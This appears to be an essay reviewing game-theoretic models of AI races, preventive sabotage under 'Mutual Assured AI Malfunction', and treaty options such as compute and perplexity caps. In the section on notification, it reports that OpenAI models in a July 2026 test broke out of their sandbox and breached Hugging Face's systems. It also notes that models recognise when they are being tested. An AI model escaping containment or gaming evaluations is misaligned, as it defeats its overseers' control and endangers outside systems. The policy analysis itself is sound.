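Economists and philosophers have used game theory to study how competition affects caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so taking precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

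A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds. Here *e* measures enmity, and at *e* = 1 a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking. The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 1.5, calculated from the model's formulas.

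| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

In the model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams and more enmity between them. Surprisingly, it is least likely when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. With two teams and an enmity of 1, teams without this information all choose a safety level of 0.75. A team that knows its own capability sets its safety level at half that capability. The strongest possible team still chooses 0.75, but every weaker team takes more risk because it is unlikely to win otherwise and so has little to lose.

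When everyone's capability is public, the winner's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 1, a team that leads by 0.2 takes few precautions and has an 80% chance of causing a disaster, while a team that leads by 1 or more can be completely safe. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's argument for a large lead and suggests that close races are the most dangerous.

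*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies the result about information. Rivals may compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn that they are close. Public information is more dangerous than private information only if small leads usually decide the race, as they might in a rapid takeoff; otherwise it helps.

### A worked example

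Armstrong and colleagues' teams can't make agreements. A simpler example shows when two states would want to keep one. The numbers are purely illustrative.

Suppose two equally capable states each choose whether to race or hold back. Each gets 6 if both hold back, 10 if it wins and −10 if its rival wins. If both race, each gets 0 on average because it is equally likely to win or lose. A loss-of-control disaster subtracts 100 from each state's payoff, whoever caused it. Suppose also that disaster is twice as likely when both race as when only one does.

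If a lone racer causes a disaster with probability *p*, it can expect

$$10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$$

The table shows a state's expected payoff at three levels of risk. Each heading gives the percentage chance of disaster with one racer, followed by the chance with two.

| State's choice | Rival's choice | 1% and 2% | 5% and 10% | 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | Hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
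| Race | Hold back | 8.9 | 4.5 | −1 |
| Hold back | Race | −10.9 | −14.5 | −19 |
| Race | Race | −2 | −10 | −20 |

At 1%, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 8.9 instead of 6 if its rival holds back, and −2 instead of −10.9 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get −2 each, although each would have got 6 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back would be worthless unless something punished the state that broke it.

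Once the risk passes about 3.6%, 10 − 110*p* falls below 6, and a state does better to hold back if its rival does. At 5%, each state does best by matching its rival, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects of the other. At that risk, a state should hold back if it is more than 75% confident that its rival will. At 8%, it would need only 20% confidence. Above about 9%, it should hold back even if it is sure the rival will race, because adding a second racer would do more harm than being overtaken.

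### How other models change the picture

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds a similar switch. In this RAND model, a state compares the shared cost of accelerating with the extra reward from being first. Suppose accelerating against a restrained rival raises a state's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, and being first is worth 20 more than being second. Accelerating then gains the state 4 on average. If the cost is less than 4, the states face a prisoner's dilemma. If it is higher, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual acceleration. Restraint is never the best reply to a rival that accelerates, because the model assumes that two states racing are no more dangerous than one.

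*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible worlds, including the three outcomes in the worked example. In "preemption" both states race, in "safe harmony" both hold back, and in "trust" either of these outcomes can last. In the fourth, "subversion", the leader holds back for fear of disaster, while the state behind races because it sees a chance to overtake.

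Roussel and colleagues assume, based on surveys of experts, that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Their formulas imply that two equal rivals in a winner-takes-all race can sustain a mutual pause once a catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. At about 8.9 times, each would pause whatever the other did. Those thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2 if the rivals are twice as uncertain about what it takes to build superintelligence, because neither can be confident that racing would succeed.

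In their model, a leader also has less to lose than the follower from a pause that both sides observe. The leader keeps its better odds of winning, while the follower gives up the chance to take risks and overtake it. Dodge and Hochberg predict roughly the opposite, and the difference again depends on whether the follower would cheat.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is more pessimistic. Root models the US and China, starting from a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation would produce the most economic growth but each state prefers to sabotage the other. The competition gets worse when Root adds "wonder weapons" based on AGI breakthroughs, adds the possibility of a preemptive strike, or repeats the game. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes accumulating dangers to both sides, such as misuse or misaligned AI.

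Abraham and colleagues find that facing the choice repeatedly can help states hold back under some conditions. Each state may hold back because it knows that racing once would make its rival race forever after. This requires that restraint benefit each state more than mutual racing before AGI arrives, that AGI be unlikely to arrive in any given round, and that each state be able to detect cheating. A rapid takeoff would weaken the threat of retaliation, because if both states expect AGI within a round or two, little time remains to punish cheating.

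Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model a race between two profit-seeking companies, each of which can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible whenever the most advanced AI gets ahead of it. Fudenberg and Koh had in mind the slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September 2026, with support from the heads of other US labs, and they think the results might also apply to the US and China.

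Suppose both companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if they raced and 5% if they kept pace with safety research. If they start level with each other and with safety, both would do better by pacing themselves when racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year. Much as in the worked example, only racing is stable at low risk, both racing and pacing are stable at intermediate risk, and pacing prevails at high risk. If AI is already ahead of safety when a pause begins, the risk continues until safety catches up.

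Secrecy makes cooperation harder in this model. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more attractive. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose once and can't react to each other, so learning that a rival is close gives a team a reason to gamble. When states can respond over time, they can punish a rival if they learn it has sped up, and the prospect of being caught discourages cheating. States that want to slow down therefore probably need information about each other's conduct, even though information about capabilities could sometimes make them more reckless.

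### Which disagreements change the answer?

Each row below changes one assumption in the worked example, starting from the case with risks of 5% and 10%, to show which beliefs matter most. An even race is still worth the average of winning and being overtaken.

| Changed assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Hold back if more than 75% confident that the rival will |
| Being overtaken costs 5 instead of 10 | Hold back if more than 57% confident |
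| Being overtaken costs 50 | Hold back if more than 94% confident |
| Winning alone is worth 20 instead of 10 | Race whatever the rival does |
| A disaster costs 1,000 instead of 100 | Hold back whatever the rival does |

Dodge and Hochberg put the chance that a treaty would really limit cutting-edge work in authoritarian states at essentially zero. If they are right, the US should race when the risk of disaster is 5%, because holding back at that risk requires 75% confidence that China will hold back too. At a 10% risk, however, the US would do better to hold back even if it knew that China would race. The case for racing therefore depends on both a rival that cheats and a fairly low risk of disaster.

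If nuclear deterrence would survive AI, as Fearon argues, being overtaken is less dangerous and restraint is less frightening. The Rideout strategy would have the same effect if it worked, although Frelinger and Mueller don't propose a slowdown. A belief that the winner will dominate everyone encourages racing because it makes winning seem more valuable and losing seem worse. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that belief. It argues that rivals could use cyberattacks to stop a leader from getting far ahead, and that an intelligence explosion would itself increase the risk of losing control. Both points reduce the expected benefit of winning, so racing is no longer a dominant strategy (the best choice whatever the rival does).

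The two states also need similar estimates of the risk. If the US believes the risks are 5% and 10% but China believes they are 1% and 2%, China will race whatever the US does, and the US's best response is to race too. One optimistic government is enough to prevent an agreement that both would accept if they shared the more pessimistic view.

Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about AI, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. This is modest evidence about what states would do. Much of it dates from 2023 and 2024, and the US has since dropped some of its policies from then. The two-player models also leave out domestic politics. A US president facing an election might care more about the next four years than about the country's long-term interest.

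RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise on a US-China race to AGI in which beliefs about the size of the first-mover advantage also shaped the advice participants gave. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend measures against Chinese AI. They also wanted the US government to be able to assess quickly whether AGI would give its owner a durable advantage.

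CNAS thinks policymakers should manage the tension between competition and cooperation instead of choosing one. It recommends keeping US technology and resources out of Chinese AI development while opening diplomatic channels with China to discuss AGI. It also wants the government to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. These measures could conflict. Export controls might preserve the lead that would let the US slow down safely, but China could see them, and especially preparations to intervene, as signs that the US intends to race.

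## Would states attack or sabotage a rival's AI project?

A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and it can be much smaller than a war. In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller counts cyberattacks, sabotage and coercive threats as preventive attacks, along with missile strikes, and notes that states have used or considered nearly all of these against nuclear programmes.

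Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, during its war with the US, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But attacking an enemy's assets in an existing war is very different from starting a conflict to hold back a rival's AI.

### Why a state might fight before it weakens

War destroys lives and wealth on both sides, so two states can usually do better by agreeing to the outcome they expect from a war without fighting it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon argued that one reason they sometimes fail to do this is that a rising state can't credibly promise not to demand more once it is stronger, since no higher authority will hold it to the old terms. A declining state may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. Robert Powell developed this argument in 2006, showing that a large enough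 shift in power can cause war even when each side knows the other's strength and aims.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose two equally strong states split benefits worth 10 a year, and only the next ten years matter. Each would get 50 if they kept sharing equally. But one of them is a year away from a takeoff that would let it take everything. If the other state waits, it gets 5 this year and nothing afterwards. If it fights now, it has an even chance of winning the whole 100, so it can expect 50 minus its losses from the war. It does better to fight if those losses are less than 45. The rising state could offer its own share of this year's benefits, but that would add only 5. A binding promise to keep sharing equally would remove the reason to fight.

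Doubt about the takeoff makes war much less attractive. If the declining state thinks its rival has only a 20% chance of gaining this power, waiting is worth 41 on average. War is then the better choice only if its losses are below 9, and those of a nuclear war would be far greater.

A state loses less through sabotage than through war, but also achieves less. If takeoff were certain and sabotage delayed it by two years, the declining state would keep its share for that much longer, a gain of 10. If nuclear war would mean a loss of 1,000, a 1% chance of escalation to it would cancel out that gain.

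### When would an attack be likely?

In the RAND paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AGI. They consider four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. After examining three scenarios, they conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

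An attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, according to passages quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*. The danger is even greater if they expect rapid change and a lasting first-mover advantage. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack.

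Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This fits Fearon's theory, because a leading state whose rivals are catching up is also a declining state. It would also know what AGI can do, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would be acting on a forecast. A short US lead could therefore tempt Washington, as well as Beijing, to attack.

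Historical cases suggest that states are wary of attacking powerful rivals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) notes that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The US did bomb Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

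China's leaders would also have to believe that a takeoff was coming. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will watch US projects closely and says US labs probably couldn't hide their technical progress. It also says influential people in China seem more likely than their US counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. China might therefore see the start of an intelligence explosion without recognising it as a threat.

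Because Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive AGI, he sees no case for preemptive attacks. He adds that if we imagine godlike AI, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere, including at home, since no government could be trusted with it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang made the case for MAIM in March 2025. They argued that no major power will allow a rival to build superintelligence, because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of its AI and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They concluded that other states will sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that a state that expects this has less reason to try.

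In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a ladder of responses, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also think mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, and that states need only recognise this for deterrence to work.

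The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), under which a state avoids attacking because its victim could still retaliate. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state avoids finishing an AI project because its rivals would attack before it could.

For MAIM to remain stable, several conditions must hold:

- **Visible projects.** States must be able to tell a bid for superintelligence from a data centre that runs ordinary AI services.
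- **Known red lines.** Each state must know what its rivals won't tolerate. The main activity that Hendrycks and colleagues want to deter is fully autonomous AI research.
- **Sabotage that works.** States must not protect their projects too well. The precedent is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the US and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that both stayed vulnerable. Hendrycks and colleagues think burying the largest data centres would be impractical anyway, since construction would take three to five times as long and the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars.
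- **Limited retaliation.** Rivals should make the ladder clear in advance so that neither mistakes sabotage for the start of a war, and should build large data centres far from cities.

They don't expect this standoff to last for decades. Its purpose is to delay superintelligence until states have better ways to check on each other.

### Would states know when to act?

Critics have challenged all of these conditions. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) reports the main objections and replies to them.

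Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that the US or China could gain a decisive advantage with a lead of only months. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automating AI research might let a state turn even a small lead into a large one. This is possible but far from certain, given the evidence on returns to research effort.

Wildeford, Delaney and David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also question whether governments would have the foresight to act against a racing rival. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, and that many US security analysts already understand the stakes. This is good reason to think states will have the option of sabotage, but weaker evidence that leaders would use it, because they would have to risk a crisis with a nuclear power over a technology that doesn't exist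 yet.

Abecassis also argues that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks of starting, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support earlier red lines if necessary. They are probably right about the speed, because current estimates of the returns to research effort suggest that the acceleration would take many months even without other bottlenecks.

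A harder problem is that automation arrives gradually, as it has at Anthropic. A rival that waited for fully autonomous research, which comes at the end of this process, might act too late, but there is no obvious earlier point at which to act.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. US generals have indicated that they would respond with nuclear force to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But everyone would notice a nationwide blackout, whereas a company could automate its research without outsiders knowing how far it had progressed.

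### Would the threat stop a determined rival?

Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND point out that a state would lose its AI programme whether it stopped voluntarily or suffered sabotage. Abecassis likewise thinks sabotage would not hurt a determined state enough to deter it. If superintelligence were worth 100 to a state and sabotage succeeded nine times out of ten, trying to build it would still be worth 10 on average, minus the money spent, while stopping would be worth nothing.

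Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a state might race anyway, but think MAIM would still help. Rivals could escalate their interference to show their alarm, and could steer the state towards less dangerous methods by reserving the worst threats for automated AI research. Protecting the project would use money that could have gone into research. If the state still refused to negotiate, its rivals would have clear evidence of its intentions.

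This reply partly changes the claim by making MAIM a way to slow a rival down and learn what it wants, even if deterrence fails. Deterring a determined state would probably require threatening more than its AI programme. The top of the escalation ladder includes threats to other assets, but the risk of a wider war is also greatest there. Threatening only to damage the rival's AI in return wouldn't do much to stop sabotage either, because, as Mueller notes, a state losing the race might willingly sacrifice its own programme to destroy the leader's.

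### Could sabotage stay limited?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the threat behind MAIM isn't credible, because neither the US nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is much more fragile, since it depends on a few huge sites, labs with lax security and supply chains that are easy to interrupt. Disabling one leading project may well be easier than destroying a whole industry. But if a takeoff depends mainly on software, it could continue in the surviving data centres, so a limited attack might only delay it.

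Wildeford and Delaney argue that under MAIM, states could not rely on retaliation or on identifying an attacker, as they can under MAD. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM requires neither, because the fear of losing a project deters states even if nobody knows who would attack it. Attribution still matters for keeping the conflict small, because a victim that couldn't identify the saboteur might retaliate against the wrong country. Mueller also points out that a state is hard to deter if it expects its attack to remain secret.

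Rehman and colleagues fear that each side would watch the other with near paranoia and might attack too early because of poor intelligence. Mazarr quotes their warning of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence creates this danger, and that MAIM would reduce it through clear escalation ladders, talks and inspections. They are right that MAIM didn't create the incentive to attack. But a state that adopted a policy of preventive sabotage would have to prepare for it, and its rival might see the preparations as a sign of imminent attack. The measures that would make MAIM safer also require a good deal of cooperation, and the default version, which lacks them, is the most dangerous.

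### Should AI projects be easy or hard to attack?

Advocates of MAIM want AI projects to stay vulnerable, while their critics at RAND mostly want to protect them. Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with enough spare capacity to survive the loss of some sites. Mazarr wants similar protection, better intelligence about Chinese AI, and formal commitments by the US and China not to preempt each other's AI progress. He also wants each country to be sure of its ability to retaliate, which he considers the true source of Cold War stability.

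This disagreement depends largely on the speed of the takeoff. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and reach some fields much earlier than others, so that no state gains complete dominance at any single moment. In that case, protecting a project makes an attack less tempting and gives a rival little extra reason for fear. In a rapid takeoff, a rival might be terrified of a project it couldn't stop, and might attack before the defences were complete.

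Mueller notes that a state can't maximise both its protection against attack and the vulnerability that reassures its rival. He favours some measures that would help whichever of these a state prioritises, such as holding US-China talks on shared risks and getting better at identifying attackers. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military potential, although AI companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate it when seeking investors.

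### Could the leader promise not to dominate?

If preventive war happens because a rival's promises aren't credible, more credible promises could help avoid it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the US could show that it wouldn't threaten other countries' survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage. They identify two main difficulties. A vastly more powerful US could ignore penalties that would restrain it today, and its intentions could change as new leaders took office or as it neared dominance.

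In their game-theoretic model, an aggressive US gains *V* from dominating its rival but loses *m* by breaking a public promise not to do so, so it keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. If *V* is 100 and *m* is 30, an aggressive US would make the same promise as a peaceful one, then break it once it had the advantage. Spending money in advance to demonstrate good intentions doesn't solve the problem, because an aggressive US would also spend it to avoid an attack, and the money would already be gone when it decided whether to dominate.

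This is the hardest case, in which the rival is certain that the US will gain the advantage. A real rival would be unsure whether such an advantage was possible, whether the US would get it, and whether the US would abuse it. Suppose the rival thinks being dominated would be ten times as bad as fighting a preventive war that was sure to work. It would then attack only if it put the chance of being dominated above 10%. If it gave each of the three conditions a 50% chance, the chance of being dominated would be 12.5%, and it would attack. If US reassurances reduced the chance of abuse to 30%, the chance of being dominated would fall to 7.5%, and it would not attack. The reassurances might need to last only until the rival caught up.

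Patell and Guest consider a wide range of measures, including these:

| Measure | Why a rival might believe it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledges and regular talks | Breaking a pledge would damage the US's reputation | A dominant US might not care |
| Training AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty | The models should refuse to help with an attack | The training is cheap to undo, and the US might have secret models |
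| Giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert action | A president would face more opposition | Voters might not punish a successful attack |
| Keeping many US AI chips in another jurisdiction | The host could seize or destroy them if the US broke its word | The US might take them back by force, or no longer need them |
| Building weapons that fire only in response to an attack | The US couldn't use them for a first strike | The US might deceive their sensors or build other weapons |
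| Locking or destroying key US assets automatically after a US first strike | Punishment wouldn't depend on a political decision | The US could build new systems without the mechanism |

The US could start on the first three fairly soon, but they would provide only modest reassurance. Congress, for instance, has had trouble controlling the use of force, and the Trump administration maintained that it didn't need congressional approval to bomb Iran in 2025. The other three would be more convincing if they worked, but Patell and Guest themselves think the US is very unlikely to accept such limits on its sovereignty today, and most of the technology doesn't exist.

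Storing chips abroad looks like the most practical of the stronger measures, because the US could keep using them remotely in peacetime. But a rival would need to know how many chips remained at home. Some measures could also backfire. For example, if the US announced new rules for secret AI weapons, its rivals might conclude that it was close to building them.

Restraint could therefore reduce the risk of attack when a rival is uncertain, but it would do little to reassure a rival convinced it was about to lose everything. It also addresses only one of the two fears behind MAIM, that a state will use AI to dominate others. The other fear is that the state will lose control of its AI, which could happen even if it sincerely promises not to dominate anyone.

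### What would the threat of sabotage do to treaties?

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would break an AI treaty not backed by a threat of force. They also argue that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections, since a rival has less reason to attack a project it can see is harmless. A state that expects to lose a dangerous project anyway also gives up less by agreeing to stop it.

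However, this incentive works only if signing the treaty makes a state safer. A state whose rival might sabotage its data centres even if it complied would do better to hide them. An agreement could deal with this by combining limits on AI with a pledge not to attack declared and inspected sites. Mazarr's mutual pledges would then reward compliance, and only secret projects would face the threat of sabotage.

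Sabotage could also help enforce a treaty by stopping a violation before the violator benefited from it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a joint off-switch, which would let states shut down a dangerous project together. Secret sabotage is less suitable for enforcement because the violator might not realise it was being punished, and other countries could not check whether it had really broken the rules. An open response would be clearer but would look much more like an act of war.

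The biggest problem is that inspectors who learn where a country keeps its AI chips also learn what a saboteur would need to know. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems could inspect a facility and report only whether it was following the rules. This might protect commercial and military secrets, but it wouldn't conceal the facility's location. Mazarr's advice to hide and disperse AI infrastructure would protect it from attack but make a treaty harder to verify. States that threaten sabotage before they can offer a workable inspection scheme may therefore drive the most dangerous projects into hiding.

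## What could an agreement restrict?

States could agree to anything from calling each other after an accident to halting AI development completely. Heavier restrictions address more of the dangers of a rapid takeoff, but they require states to give up more and accept closer inspection.

### Notification, banned uses and testing

The least restrictive measure is a promise to tell other states about serious incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test broke out of their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. They reached the internet and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. If they had breached a Chinese ministry instead, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack. A US-China channel for reporting AI incidents would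 make such a mistake less likely, but it wouldn't make the incidents rarer or slow a takeoff.

States could also ban particular uses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, suggests a joint US-Chinese commitment not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. MIRI's *Summary* presents this as the first stage of a much stronger treaty. Such a ban addresses deliberate harm by governments, but they would keep the capability and could quickly break their commitment. The ban also has no effect on an AI system that acts without orders.

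Tests before deployment would catch some models that are easy to misuse or hard to control. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called in November for laws requiring risk assessments and independent testing, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. An intelligence explosion would run on models that a developer uses internally, so tests before public release could come too late. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A treaty could require outside testers at both points. But models can often recognise a test, and the tests would slow development only if models failed them.

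Delaying releases for testing might do little to reduce the leading country's lead. If US labs held each model back for another six months, Chinese labs would have about six months' fewer new models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects the gap between the two countries to stay about the same or even widen.

### Limits on automated AI research

A limit on automated research would directly restrict the feedback loop. Anthropic has adopted a mild version for itself. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier lab wait 60 to 90 days, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev.

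How much a wait slows development depends on how long each generation of models takes to build. If a generation takes three months, a 14-day wait makes it about 15% longer and a 90-day wait doubles it. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the lab could keep using its previous model during the wait. The wait might be more valuable as a chance to find a dangerous flaw in a model before it helps design its successor.

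Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety work from the 14-day rule, and techtrenches.dev objects that the company decides what qualifies. Two rival governments would have the same argument with much less goodwill. Better measurements might narrow the disagreement. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how a lab divides its computing power between activities. A treaty could cap the amount of AI research that AI performs or regulate how labs divide their computing power.

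Even under a well-enforced limit, human researchers could keep improving AI, including by using more chips if they could get them. The limit would also do nothing about the misuse of existing models.

### Caps on training compute

Training compute is the most obvious thing to cap, because it is a single number and large amounts of it require expensive, specialised chips. In 2023 Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty whose main provision was a global compute cap that would ban developing AI systems using more than an agreed amount of computation. They also proposed emergency response plans and a new international organisation to enforce the cap.

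A cap would block the most predictable route to more capable AI, training larger models. But algorithms improve, so a permitted training run yields a more capable model each year, and developers can get much more from a model they have already trained. In 2023, no model had taken 10^26 FLOP to train, and a treaty could have set its cap there to stop anything much larger than the models of the time. Most Claude models released in 2026 took less than that and many took far less, according to figures from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, so the treaty would have allowed most of them.

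### Limits on capability itself

One response is to limit the abilities of trained systems instead of the inputs to training. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents these limits as a way to preserve human control while still building smarter AI. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand.

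OpenAI's leaders used to be more pessimistic about limits. In 2023, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. The new proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, so for now it is closer to a code of conduct for companies than to arms control.

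Altman and Brockman's preferred yardstick, alongside other evaluations, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. At each point in the text, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

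In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, where lower is better. If the scores use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model. Despite this seemingly modest increase, the recent model was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics one after another. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

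He argues that perplexity has remained informative since GPT-2, while models have mastered one benchmark after another, and that it registers progress whether people or AI systems produced it. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's monitors that read a model's written reasoning. He has not set the limit or a date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes.

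Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan welcomes OpenAI's openness and publishes Anthropic's figures, but points out that the measure covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward the model for solving problems. This omission matters for OpenAI's own models. The table uses Kaplan's figures as IT之家 reports them, and the capability score comes from Anthropic's own benchmark index.

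| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A perplexity limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A limit at GPT-4's level would hardly have slowed progress over that period.

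Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make misalignment worse if the rewards are badly designed. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining have shown less misalignment. Misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for the small Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weak evidence, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, but it suggests the limit could make some models less safe.

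Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the deliberately crude example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. Auditors would spot that trick, but they would have to read training code and data to catch subtler ones. Companies would also keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If one of them broke the limit, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump.

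Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because time gained now is useful even if some of the progress is made up later, and because the industry could improve a standard once one existed. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including benchmark scores after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, outside auditors based at the labs, and a delay before new models help to build their successors. A combination is better than perplexity alone. But all these measures require outsiders to examine models that companies and governments guard closely, so they seem better suited to an agreement between US labs than to one between Washington and Beijing.

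### A joint international project

States could also develop the most advanced AI together and ban such work elsewhere. This would address the race itself, because a single project has no competitor to beat and so has less reason to cut corners. Its members would also have less reason to fear each other if they really shared control.

An international project to build superintelligence would not make the AI safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that nobody, including international bodies, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. The project could therefore lose control of a superintelligence just as a company could. It would also give enormous power to whoever ran it and teach every member how to build the same technology at home. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally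 monitored project as one of the conditions for ending a halt, once alignment research has a record of success.

### The MIRI draft treaty

Scher and colleagues, all from MIRI, have written the most detailed proposal for a full halt. It first appeared in November 2025, and Scher and colleagues published it again in conference proceedings in July 2026. The treaty would stop the development of more capable general-purpose AI, potentially for decades, while allowing people to go on using existing models. Its main rules are based on training compute:

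| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
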